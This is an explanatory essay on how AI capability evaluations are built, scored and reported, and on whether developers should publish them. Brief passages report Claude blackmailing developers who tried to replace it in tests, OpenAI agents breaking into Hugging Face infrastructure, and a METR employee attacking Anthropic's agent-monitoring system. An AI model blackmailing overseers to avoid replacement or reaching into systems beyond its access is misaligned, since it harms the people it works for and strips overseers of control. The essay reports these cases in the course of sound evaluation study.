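# Publishing AI Evaluation Methods and Tasks So That Outsiders Can Judge Them

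## What an evaluation is and what outsiders see of it

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks under stated conditions, scores the results by a stated rule, and takes the score as evidence about some ability, such as writing working software or advising on laboratory work. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before releasing a model. They publish some of the results in a document called a model report, system card or model card, and cite them when they say the model is safe to release. Outsiders then have to decide how far to believe that claim, usually without having seen the test.

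### From the claim to the conclusion

An evaluation begins with a claim that could turn out false, such as "This model can find the fault in a failed virology experiment about as often as a trained biologist." "This model is strong at biology" is too vague to test. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to settle why they are testing, and then exactly which ability to measure, before they choose any questions. (The network is a group of nine countries and the European Union that works on shared testing methods.) How the test should run depends on the kind of claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about what a model can do at its best, comparisons between models, and claims about safeguards, which are the filters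 and monitors that stop a model from helping with harm. An evaluator comparing two models keeps the conditions equal, but the resulting scores may understate the most that either model can do, because measuring that requires conditions fitted to the model.

The evaluator next needs items. An item is one question or task, such as a multiple-choice question about a laboratory protocol or a broken program that the model has to repair. Evaluators also call an item a "task", "problem" or "sample". A benchmark is a fixed set of items that many people reuse.

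A model receives the test items through a harness, the software that provides its prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying a failed step. Some sources call this a "scaffold". For a quiz, the harness can be a few lines of instructions. It matters much more for an agent, a model that uses tools and works through a task in many steps. OpenAI notes that a model may finish a long task in a harness that saves its progress and retries failed actions, but never finish it in a simpler one. Evaluators therefore try different prompts, tools and settings to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. Too little of it, or under-elicitation, gives a score below the model's real ability.

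The model then attempts the items. Its output varies from run to run, so careful evaluators give it several tries at each. Each try is called a trial, and the full record of what the model wrote and did in a trial is called the transcript. A scoring rule turns each trial into a mark. The marker can be an answer key, test software, a human expert, or a second model that works from a written rubric. The mark can depend on whether the rule checks the transcript or the actual result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked" while the database holds no reservation. A rule that checks only the transcript would pass it.

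The way an evaluator combines trial results can greatly change the reported score. If a model succeeds in 75% of its trials on every item and gets three trials per item, an evaluator who counts an item only when all three trials succeed will report about 42%, as Anthropic calculates. An evaluator who counts an item when at least one trial succeeds will report about 98%.

The last part of an evaluation is the conclusion. To reach one, someone has to say which scores would count for the claim and which against it, ideally before seeing any. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives a hypothetical example. An evaluator announces in advance that a score below 60% on a troubleshooting test will be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because science undergraduates score 60% on it. (A measured score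 from a described group of people is called a human baseline.) A higher score will be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and a reason for more testing.

Real reports often skip this step. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually did not explain why their results, many of which looked strong, pointed to safety. For example, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. It reported four biology tests for o3, which scored close to the ceiling on one and matched or beat the human experts on the other three. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* objects that OpenAI did not say how it got from those scores to "on the cusp", or which scores would have changed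 its conclusion.

### One line from a report

Suppose a model report describes a biology test in a single sentence: "The model scored 62% on our private 60-question laboratory troubleshooting test." This example is invented, but McCaslin and colleagues complain that some real reports present private tests with little documentation. The score means the model answered 37 questions correctly. A reader who knows only that can interpret the result in at least five ways, not all of them compatible.

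| Reading | What the 62% would then amount to | Fact that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The test is easy | Beginners do as well, so the model has shown little | Beginners' scores on the same questions, and the score from pure guessing |
| The test is hard | Practising experts score lower, so the model has overtaken them | The scores of a described group of experts on the same questions |
| The setup was weak | A floor, which better tools or more attempts would raise | The harness, the budget, the number of refusals, and whether the score was still rising when the evaluator stopped |
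| The model had memorised answers | Partly recall, which would not carry over to new problems | The model's score on newly written questions of the same difficulty |
| The answer key is faulty | A number that could be off in either direction | The share of the key that independent experts reject, with the model's answer to each item |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. The question format matters for the same reason, since guessing earns 25% on questions with four options and 50% on questions with two.

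A test is contaminated when its items or their answers are in a model's training data or within the model's reach during the test. This is less likely when nobody has published the items, but a developer may have built its private test from a public one. For o3, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice set about laboratory protocols, into open-ended questions.

A few errors in the answer key can change an evaluation's conclusion. If experts found nine wrong answers in the key, the true total could be as low as 28 right answers (47%) if the model had been credited for making the same nine mistakes, or as high as 46 (77%) if it had been marked down for nine correct answers. With the 60% line in McCaslin and colleagues' specimen, two fewer right answers would be enough to turn weak evidence for a worrying skill into strong evidence against it. People who build tests routinely suspect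 such faults. Anthropic advises that when one of the strongest models fails an item in every one of many trials, the item is more often broken than too hard.

A developer could publish nearly everything in the right-hand column without revealing any of the 60 questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for roughly this division when regulators rely on test scores. Developers would have to disclose how difficulty is spread across the questions, whether anyone has tested for contamination, who wrote the hardest questions and when the test last changed, but they could keep the live questions private.

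### Who is outside, and what reaches them

Outside observers are people who neither built the evaluation nor work for the model's developer, such as academic researchers, regulators, journalists, customers, and rival laboratories. Most of them see only the public model report. The amount of detail varies even within one report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 report gave, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable details for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another.

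An outsider can rerun a public test on any model that is on sale, but cannot rerun a test made up of 60 private questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reran GPQA, a public set of difficult science questions, on models from 2023 to 2025, and most developers' own scores closely matched its results.

Governments and company boards may learn more, in confidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the safety policies of twelve developers. Anthropic promised the most, with summaries of its evaluations for the public and information for government bodies, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. Google DeepMind wrote only that it would aim to inform governments if a model reached one of its critical capability levels and posed a material risk to the public, and it did not commit to publishing evaluation results. Journalists and customers cannot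 check what such a briefing contained.

A much smaller group gets to use the model before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an outside evaluator sends prompts over the internet to a pre-release version, sometimes a variant that does not refuse harmful requests. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has also given two such evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, records of its models' intermediate reasoning. An evaluator with this kind of access can run its own tests but cannot check the developer's 62% without the items and the transcripts.

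In 2026 two developers gave outside evaluators more access than before. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, but even then they could not query the model involved. Neither visit was about capability scores. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

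What the public learns from this depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. Charnock and colleagues describe options ranging from no information, to a bare statement that a review took place, to a summary, to a detailed report. They recommend a detailed report at least every quarter, with a narrow right for the developer to redact sensitive information. At the end of 2025, none of the twelve developers covered in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had committed to letting outside evaluators write independently and without suppression.

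### A complete report, a good test, a safe model

People who ask for more disclosure want the report to be complete. Whether the report is complete, whether the evaluation is good, and whether the model is safe are separate questions that each need their own evidence, though it is easy to assume that a complete report means a good evaluation and therefore a safe model.

McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM, their own standard, grades only the reporting. They warn that a developer can satisfy it while describing evaluations that are "highly flawed", and that nobody should use the grade to judge whether a model is safe. For the invented test, a developer might disclose that undergraduates scored 61%, that the model had no tools, and that a tenth of the answer key was wrong. The report would be excellent even though the test was nearly worthless. A developer can also run a careful test and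 describe it in one line, which leaves outsiders unable to tell it from a careless one.

The literature on evaluation may itself lean towards reporting. In the guidance that *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed, reporting and transparency were the most common themes, while norms for running the tests came up much less often.

A good test can also be used to support a bad claim. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) tell policymakers to ask what the developer is claiming, what the evaluator actually tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, which they regard as a rigorous benchmark that people often use to support inflated claims about reasoning. So a headline about the scores that Epoch AI confirmed can be wrong even when the scores are accurate and the questions are sound.

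Safety is even further removed from what a test score measures. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* distinguishes between arguing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities and arguing that it is safe despite having them. A low score on a good capability test supports the first argument. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. For those models, the case for safety depends on whether filters block harmful answers and whether extremists could obtain the model itself, and a troubleshooting score is not evidence about either.

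### Where the request for disclosure came from

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each model with a "model card", a record of one or two pages stating the model's intended uses, the measures of its performance and the data behind them, with separate results for different groups of people. The concern at the time was errors like those of commercial face-recognition systems, which had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT. The documents that came with such software gave buyers very little warning of these errors. Model cards were meant for policymakers and the people a model affects, as well as engineers, and did not require companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

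In 2024, Stein-Perlman drew up a list of practices for laboratories that test their models for dangerous capabilities. The recommendations already existed, but nobody had collected them. He recommended that laboratories publish their questions, tasks and methodology along with their results. They should also describe their elicitation in enough detail for observers to judge how powerful the harness was. A laboratory that keeps its harness secret should show that it works, for instance by running the same model in the strongest relevant open-source harness and comparing the scores. Before release, outside evaluators should get a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and they should be free to publish what they find.

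The list has one large exception, for tests that would be dangerous to publish, mainly those on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For these tests, Stein-Perlman asks the laboratory to publish a small subset and offer more to other laboratories, governments and relevant auditors.

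## The case for publishing and the arguments against it

People who want fuller evaluation reports expect five benefits. Outsiders would catch mistakes, safety claims would become checkable, governments would judge risks better, forecasters would have a record to extend, and researchers could build on each other's tests. McCaslin and colleagues use versions of all five to justify STREAM. The most serious objection is that the same information helps companies build more powerful models sooner. Other objections concern developers' time, secrets and incentives.

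### Finding mistakes

The argument about mistakes depends on three premises: the people who build a test overlook some of its faults, outsiders will notice some of those faults if they can see how the test worked, and someone will act on what the outsiders find. If all three hold, publication leads to better tests and decisions.

There is good evidence that outsiders notice problems in published evaluations. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Chan re-examined OpenAI's study of whether GPT-4 helps people to design bioweapons. OpenAI had divided the work into five stages, from thinking of a weapon to releasing it, and tested each one separately. Because running five tests makes a false positive more likely, OpenAI made its threshold for significance five times stricter (the usual 5% cut-off would become 1%) and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan objected that the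 stages were parts of one task, and that adding them together did give a significant effect for people who already had some expertise. OpenAI's correction is suitable for finding out which stage became easier. Chan's total tests whether the whole task did, which seems closer to the question that matters for safety. Readers could have this argument only because OpenAI had published its method and results.

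Published code can settle a dispute over benchmark scores. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model's scores with GPT-4's from a year earlier. Microsoft researchers had reported higher scores for GPT-4, and better prompts seemed a possible explanation. Chan read Microsoft's code and found no special prompting. The researchers had used a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks used to test both.

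It is less clear whether anyone acts on such corrections. According to Stein-Perlman, other researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. He believes the model was still not dangerous, but that Meta was wrong to think its tests showed this. In the next edition of the tests, Meta acknowledged the weak setup as a limitation but used it again.

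### Checking safety claims

Outsiders can check a developer's claim that a model is safe, rather than take its word for it, only if the developer publishes the test results, explains what they mean, and says which results would have led it to conclude that the model was unsafe.

The logic of this argument is hard to fault. Stein-Perlman's June 2025 analysis of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic bears directly on whether developers already provide everything its proponents ask for. OpenAI's unexplained "on the cusp" judgement was one of the six cases he examined, and the table gives the other five.

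| Company and subject | What the company concluded | What it published | What was missing, according to Stein-Perlman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, biology | Gemini 2.5 Pro did not help consistently or completely with the key stages | Results of six multiple-choice tests | Human scores, and whether a model better than an expert could still be safe |
| Anthropic, biology | Claude Sonnet 4 did not need the stronger safeguards | Many scores, often with a "threshold" | What most of the thresholds meant, and which tests decided the matter |
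| OpenAI, hacking | Its models did not do well enough on professional-level challenges | A score of 70% on those challenges for its Deep Research system | The score that would indicate danger |
| Google DeepMind, hacking | Its models lacked dangerous skills | Scores low enough to suggest that this was true | The thresholds |
| Anthropic, hacking | It had ruled out dangerous skills | "Generally higher performance" than an earlier model on three simulated networks | The scores themselves, when the earlier model had already passed two of the three |

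Stein-Perlman objects that readers had no way to see how the scores led to the conclusions. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which graded seven developers, made the same complaint, writing that the reasoning that links a test to the risk "is usually absent". None of this shows that the models were dangerous, and in Google DeepMind's hacking tests the scores even support the company.

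Stein-Perlman also suspected that many scores were too low. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its one test of AI research, then about 0.72 after counting several attempts per task instead of one. He calls these examples cherry-picked, since outsiders can see little of how companies run their tests, so they show that large gaps occur but not how often.

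The companies do not seem to have answered Stein-Perlman, as none of the comments on his post presents itself as a reply from one of them. Anthropic had written in its report that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's, without saying how much of the gap came from weaker elicitation. One commenter defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests do not require the long memory and continued learning that real work does, so a model can do very well on them and still be of little use to a criminal. But the commenter also criticised Anthropic for not explaining itself, and could not see why, on this view, the company had treated one of its two new models as possibly dangerous and the other as safe.

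By late August 2025, the companies were relying on safeguards for their strongest models in biology, so part of the disagreement had gone. There is no sign that Stein-Perlman's criticism caused the change.

### Governments, forecasters and later researchers

McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments need evaluation evidence to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. Without it, an official may overestimate a model's risks and restrict something harmless, or underestimate them and allow a dangerous release. A dangerous release is especially harmful when anyone can download the model, because the developer cannot take it back.

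Publishing evaluations works only if officials and companies respond to what they read. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for signs that they do. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and picked out 211 findings of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer. Policymakers visibly took up 40 of these findings, and only one case involved binding action. Companies had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk.

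These figures probably overstate the neglect, because a company that fixed a problem quietly or without crediting the evaluator counts as having done nothing. Even so, evaluators had published all of these findings, and publication alone rarely produced a visible response. Stein-Perlman has the same doubt about his own field. When a reader asked "So what?", he replied that he did not expect test results to change companies' decisions much in practice and did not really see them helping governments either.

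If developers publish results for each new model, anyone can extend the trend and prepare safeguards or defences before the next one arrives. This assumes that a change in scores reflects a change in the models, but scores also depend on how the test is run and scored. On RE-Bench, Anthropic's score rose from 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 to 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR ran and scored the test differently and got 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6, which is 0.30 above Anthropic's score for the same model and ten times the gain between the two models. A forecaster who compared METR's score for the older model with Anthropic's for the newer one would conclude that AI was getting worse. The forecasting argument therefore works only if developers publish how they ran the test as well as the score.

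A forecast also has to persuade people who doubt it, and sceptics have little reason to be moved by a score from a test they cannot examine. *Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM benchmarks and forecasting* records that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, invited proposals for new benchmarks. It wanted tests that would bring researchers with very different starting views much closer to agreement on whether extreme capabilities were plausible in the near term.

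The last of the five arguments is that science accumulates when researchers can examine and repeat one another's work. McCaslin and colleagues point out that model reports often look like scientific papers but leave out basic methods. They concede that others may be unable to repeat the results even from a very detailed report, because the model version, the harness or the test may be private. The gain would therefore come mostly from shared methods. Another evaluator could copy a good grading procedure, or avoid one that failed, without reproducing the original score.

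### How far the comparisons with other industries carry

McCaslin and colleagues support their case with examples from medicine and business. The closest parallel to STREAM is CONSORT, a set of guidelines on what a report of a clinical trial should contain. They say that fields with such standards have benefited, but not by how much. A medical journal can also refuse a paper that ignores the guidelines, whereas AI developers publish their own reports, so no editor can refuse one that ignores STREAM.

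Volkswagen is a weaker comparison. The company's diesel cars had software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced emissions while it lasted. A complete and clear test report would have contained the same false figures. Outside researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road, which supports letting outsiders run their own tests more than it supports longer reports.

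Merck's painkiller Vioxx is a better comparison. Merck obscured worrying data about the drug's effect on the heart for five years before the drug came off the market. The company already had the data, so a duty to publish them would have dealt with the problem directly. This comparison is also imperfect, because doctors could eventually count the heart attacks among patients, whereas a developer's wrong conclusion that its model cannot help with a bioweapon may cause no visible harm until someone builds one.

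McCaslin and colleagues chose cases of corporate dishonesty, but most of what critics have found in AI reports looks milder. Chan warns that claims can be exaggerated unintentionally, because it is hard to know how good a model is. The cases show what can happen when companies control the evidence about their own products, but not how likely it is in AI. The Belfer Center study compares evaluators with established oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up, of which publication is a small part.

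### Whether publishing speeds up AI

Paul Christiano, whose research centre housed the team that later became METR, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) that evaluators should share tasks, evaluation frameworks, results, and even some details of how they had built the agents they tested. He accepted that this could draw more investment into AI but thought it would still reduce the risk from AI.

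Christiano's main argument is that news about capabilities informs outsiders more than it informs the people pushing hardest for faster progress, who already know the models well and are already running into shortages of chips and trained staff. Better public knowledge should improve companies' precautions and government policy, because developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions and politicians respond to what models can visibly do. As a "wild guess", he put the benefits at five to ten times the harm from any acceleration.

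Christiano also argued that some of the acceleration would be offset later, because improving AI agents now uses up easy gains that someone would otherwise have made later. He guessed that speeding up progress by a day now would slow it by half a day later, though he allowed for anything from zero to 0.9 days. On his central guess, the benefit equals the harm if a day of preparation later, when systems are more powerful, is worth two days now. He thought later time was much more valuable, because both research and policy respond to the systems that exist. He presents all of these numbers as his own judgement.

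Another of Christiano's arguments has held up less well. He expected agents to work through steps that people can read and follow, and thought that progress on such agents might itself be good for safety. Oliver Habryka replied that companies would more likely train agents end to end on complicated tasks, with results that are hard to audit. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter, report that this general kind of training has since become central at the leading companies. But Habryka still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall, and Christiano answered that his case did not depend on this argument.

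Opponents of publishing start from the same facts about investment. In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (2026), a forum discussion, Michael Dickens calls faster development "the biggest con by far". He argues that benchmarks attract money by making progress more apparent, and that they help companies learn how to improve their models. Another participant adds that benchmarks give companies a contest to win, and doubts that a test result will ever alarm people as a visible accident would. A sceptic in *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?* says that a test of AI research skill plainly helps someone building an AI to do that research, and asks who else it is supposed to help.

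Developers use benchmark results to choose data, settings and the final model version, according to *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on training methods from the RLHF Book. Barber and Denain explain that tasks with automatic graders can also be used directly to train models. An employee of one company that sells such tasks estimated that customers ask for them for training 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarking. Anyone who releases a task with its grader is therefore releasing possible training material.

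That gift is probably small for a leading company, though. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. At $2,000 each, a hundred tasks are worth $200,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in a year, which is more than 5,000 times as much. A free release could matter more to a small developer, or in a field where nobody sells good tasks yet. The calculation also covers only the value of the tasks, not any effect that an impressive score has on investors, which nobody in this debate has measured.

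Ajeya Cotra, who ran the Open Philanthropy programme, asked people who had worked on AI risk for years whether funding better measurement would do more harm than good. She expected the work to make superhuman AI arrive sooner but still favoured it. In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities* (Cotra, 2023), 11 of the 30 respondents were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. She had contacted 47 people, so a narrow majority would have been in favour even if all 17 who did not reply had been opposed.

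This is evidence of what informed people think, and it bears more on funding measurement in general than on publishing any given test. Cotra chose the people herself, and her husband, Christiano, was one of those who replied. Many were also less sure than the totals suggest, and 11 of the 30 said their first instinct was to feel torn. Habryka, who leaned positive, would have objected if the money had paid for a $5 million training run. Jonathan Uesato was more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities than about tests of general usefulness, since the former do less to advance AI.

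Nate Soares, who answered "no idea", accepted that knowledge of capabilities was more or less necessary, but he feared that evaluations would give a false sense of security and saw no workable plan for what to do once a test found something dangerous. He seems to have identified the real point of disagreement, which is whether anyone will act on the results. If nobody does, even a small acceleration makes publication a net loss, but if governments and companies do, publication would be worth it even if Christiano's ratio were far too generous. So far, the Belfer Center's figures support Soares on this question.

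Evaluators can publish less and keep some of the benefit. When METR's predecessor reported its 2023 tests, it gave the number of agents that had completed each task, which made it harder to rank the models. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested publishing only the best score by any model on each task. This would show the public how far AI had come without giving companies a ranking to compete on, but it would also prevent anyone from checking a particular company's claims about its own model.

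### Time, secrets and bad news

Developers write model reports on tight commercial schedules, and McCaslin and colleagues accept that the pressure leads to mistakes. More disclosure could make this worse. They propose a common standard with a three-page template, so that staff do not have to decide what to include each time. Stein-Perlman thinks that explaining the results and saying what would change the company's mind "should be easy", while better elicitation and real accountability would take more effort. That seems right for a company that already had reasons for its conclusion. But neither Stein-Perlman nor McCaslin and colleagues measured the hours involved, so this reply to the objection rests on judgement.

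A developer can have an honest commercial reason to keep tasks private, in addition to the risks of contamination and of spreading dangerous knowledge. Two founders told Barber and Denain that a customer pays four to five times as much for training tasks that no competitor can buy. Companies also build tasks themselves partly to hide what they are training for. But it is much harder to see what a rival would gain from knowing the number of questions, the background of the human experts or the agreement between graders. For details that a developer has to withhold, McCaslin and colleagues propose an attestation, in which an independent body sees the material and the report includes its statement. They designed this for dangerous information and extend it to other cases where publication would be against the public interest, which do not obviously include a company's wish to protect its harness.

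Critics can also quote a long report selectively. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mentioned tests in which Claude blackmailed developers who tried to replace it, and the press widely quoted those lines. A reader who looked for details complained of finding only a few lines. Anthropic later published a fuller account. The case gives little support to the usual reply that more context protects a developer from selective quotation. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Anthropic had already devoted 30 pages of the report to the model's alignment, and he was not sure which further details would have helped.

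Companies also quote results selectively, and disclosure has worked better against that. OpenAI announced GPT-4o with a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, next to lower scores for its competitors. It had let GPT-4o reason step by step but used competitors' scores obtained without that help. On equal terms, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Chan could correct the comparison partly because OpenAI's caption disclosed the method.

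A developer can also fill in every field of a standard while its tests stay poor. The Future of Life Institute's grades are consistent with this worry. Anthropic received A- for information sharing and C+ for risk assessment, OpenAI B and C, and Google DeepMind B and C-. None of the seven companies did better on risk assessment than on sharing. The grades are reviewers' opinions, and information sharing covers more than evaluation reports, so the grades cannot show that disclosure displaced better testing. McCaslin and colleagues reply that clearer reports let outsiders see which tests are poor. This is plausible, and the Meta case is an example, but developers may not then improve their tests.

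The hardest objection to answer is that a developer who must publish bad news may stop looking for it. It could drop a test that seems likely to go badly, or report results only for the model with its safeguards on, which McCaslin and colleagues say makes a model look less dangerous than it may prove to be. No one has directly measured how often publication deters companies from testing. Some evidence suggests that companies will test and publish anyway. OpenAI published scores that matched or beat human experts, and four companies said openly that their models might be dangerous in biology. But bad news seems to have had few consequences so far, judging by the Belfer Center's count of official responses, and companies may become more reluctant once a bad result can delay a launch. A rule that covers only completed tests would then reward a developer for running fewer of them. To prevent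 this, the developer would have to commit to a list of tests before seeing any results and account afterwards for each one it dropped.

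## Describing what the test measures and how it was built

A developer that commits to a list of tests in advance still has to explain why each one is on it. Under STREAM, the explanation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm that worries the developer, what they would attempt, and which of the AI model's abilities would help them. Without a threat model, readers cannot judge whether the test is a reasonable stand-in for any part of that attempt.

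### The actor, the attempt and the step

McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample text for an imaginary developer. The developer's threat model concerns a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree, who try to make one of the pathogens under the tightest US government controls. The developer assumes that many such groups fail at specialised laboratory technique, so it would worry about a model that gave accessible, PhD-level advice on technique. In its test, the model reads a description of a virology experiment and answers troubleshooting questions about it. The developer justifies this choice by reporting that its expert consultants often call troubleshooting a necessary step. It also admits that the questions leave out pathogens that people have used as weapons.

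The meaning of a score depends on who is assumed to be misusing the model. In its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic separated two threat models, one for people with basic technical backgrounds and one for state programmes with moderate resources. A model that explains standard laboratory methods well might help the first group a great deal and the second hardly at all, since a state can employ people who already know the methods. Anthropic therefore added more creative and open-ended tasks for the second group.

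A test also represents a particular way of using the model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), distinguishes a single attempt from a setting in which people rephrase the same question hundreds of times until they get the answer they want. A score from one attempt per question is weak evidence of how the model behaves in the second setting, which is more relevant to misuse.

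Even with a clear threat model, a test may poorly match the step it is supposed to represent. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compares three public tests that developers often use. Many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy resemble a science quiz, possibly because its builders wanted to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. For ProtocolQA, the builders put artificial errors into published laboratory protocols and asked models to find them, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Epoch AI considers the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the three, because its questions are about practical problems whose answers should not be on the internet. None of the three measures whether someone can do the work by hand or get into a suitable laboratory. If a developer reports "biology scores"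 without these distinctions, readers have to guess what the scores show about risk.

### Which scores would count, and when the developer decided

In McCaslin and colleagues' example, the imaginary developer justifies the 60% threshold by arguing that answering the multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory. A model that cannot match science undergraduates on the questions therefore very likely lacks the harder skill. The developer adds that about 30% of the questions cover a narrow set of techniques that most attackers would not use, which weakens the evidence.

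A low score on an easy test is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill than a low score on a hard test, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a model with the skill would score low on the easy test 2% of the time, and a model without it 60% of the time. On the hard test, these rates would be 50% and 98%. If the evaluator initially considers the two kinds of model equally likely, the results should change the estimate as follows.

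| Result | Chance that the model has the skill, after the easy test | Chance that the model has the skill, after the hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Low score | 3% | 34% |
| High score | 71% | 96% |

A model that scores low on the easy test is almost certainly not dangerous, while a low score on the hard test still leaves a one-in-three chance that it is. High scores are more informative on the hard test. Anthropic calls the easy kind "rule-out" evaluations and the hard kind "rule-in" evaluations, and says that most of its own are rule-out. Epoch AI likewise considers the public biology tests reassuring when models do badly and ambiguous when they do well.

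A developer can also set two thresholds. For a set of long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling out the capability and scores above 80% as ruling it in, with further testing needed in between. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% on one task and 63.5% on the other. Anthropic noted that the model remained below the rule-in threshold, but these scores did not rule the capability out either. To rule it out, Anthropic had to rely on other evidence, such as its expert interviews with the model and a trial with human participants.

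In that trial, people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a bioweapon, some with basic internet resources and others with Claude as well. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if the people with Claude scored no more than 2.8 times as high as the others. With Claude Opus 4 the ratio was 2.53, but Anthropic decided this was too close to the threshold to rule out the danger and applied stronger safeguards. Because Anthropic had published the threshold, readers could see that it was being more cautious than the threshold required. The upper threshold was harder for readers to understand. Anthropic associated significant additional risk with a ratio of 5, but Epoch AI noticed that the group without Claude had scored 25%, so the group with Claude would have needed 125% to reach that ratio. Anthropic did not say whether scores could exceed 100%. It also gave an alternative threshold,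 a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term.

STREAM also requires a report to state whether the developer chose its thresholds before or after the run, since someone who already knows the score can choose a threshold to suit it. The imaginary developer registered its 60% threshold with an outside body before the run. Anthropic's descriptions of its biology tests give thresholds but don't say when it set them.

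Developers have a fair reason to resist fixed thresholds, since they weigh many tests together and the science is young enough that a threshold can seem badly chosen a few months later. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* proposes a compromise in which a developer publishes in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a much higher risk than it expects, but remains free to change its mind. That seems workable, because a developer that later interpreted the evidence differently would have to do so publicly.

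### Items, format and answer key

The number of items is the easiest fact to report. If the evaluator used only part of a longer test, the report should also give the original number and say how the evaluator chose the subset. A random subset should give roughly the same score as the whole test, but a deliberately chosen one may not. For a test of software engineering, Anthropic kept only 42 problems, each estimated to take an engineer more than an hour, and Claude Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of them, or about 40%. That score is not comparable with another model's score on the full set.

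The choice of subset can decide the conclusion. LAB-Bench is a public set of biology research tests. Anthropic selected four of them and said a model would reach its threshold if it matched humans on all four. Claude Opus 4 matched humans on three but fell well short on FigQA, which asks about scientific figures, so it did not reach the threshold. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro used only the other three tests. Claude Opus 4 would have reached Anthropic's threshold if Anthropic had made the same selection. There may be good reasons to include or exclude figures, depending on whether an attacker would need to read them, but a developer should give its reason.

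The report should then state the answer format, such as multiple choice or a written protocol, which also affects how hard the test is. For an agent, it should describe what the model had to produce and what counted as success. It should also explain any unusual scoring rules. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' specimens, each question is weighted by the number of laboratory steps in its answer, so a twelve-step answer counts four times as much as a three-step one. A reader who assumed equal weights could not reproduce the score.

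The report should then state who wrote the questions and the answer key, their qualifications and employers, who checked the key, and whether the developer helped create a test that it attributes to someone else. In the specimen, two microbiologists with PhDs write the marking guide, two others independently check the questions and the guide, and the evaluator discards the five questions on which the checkers disagree. Reporting the number of discarded questions gives readers a rough idea of how contestable the material was. A key that is too rigid, for example one that rejects a correct answer in different units, makes the model look weaker than it is.

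ISED adds the date the test was written. An item that asks for the current prime minister of Canada can be valid, but its answer will go out of date.

### How people or models marked the answers

When people grade written answers, readers need to know how many graders there were, what expertise they had, how the evaluator recruited them, what instructions they received, and whether they knew which answers came from a model. Readers also need to know how often the graders agreed, though a simple percentage can be misleading.

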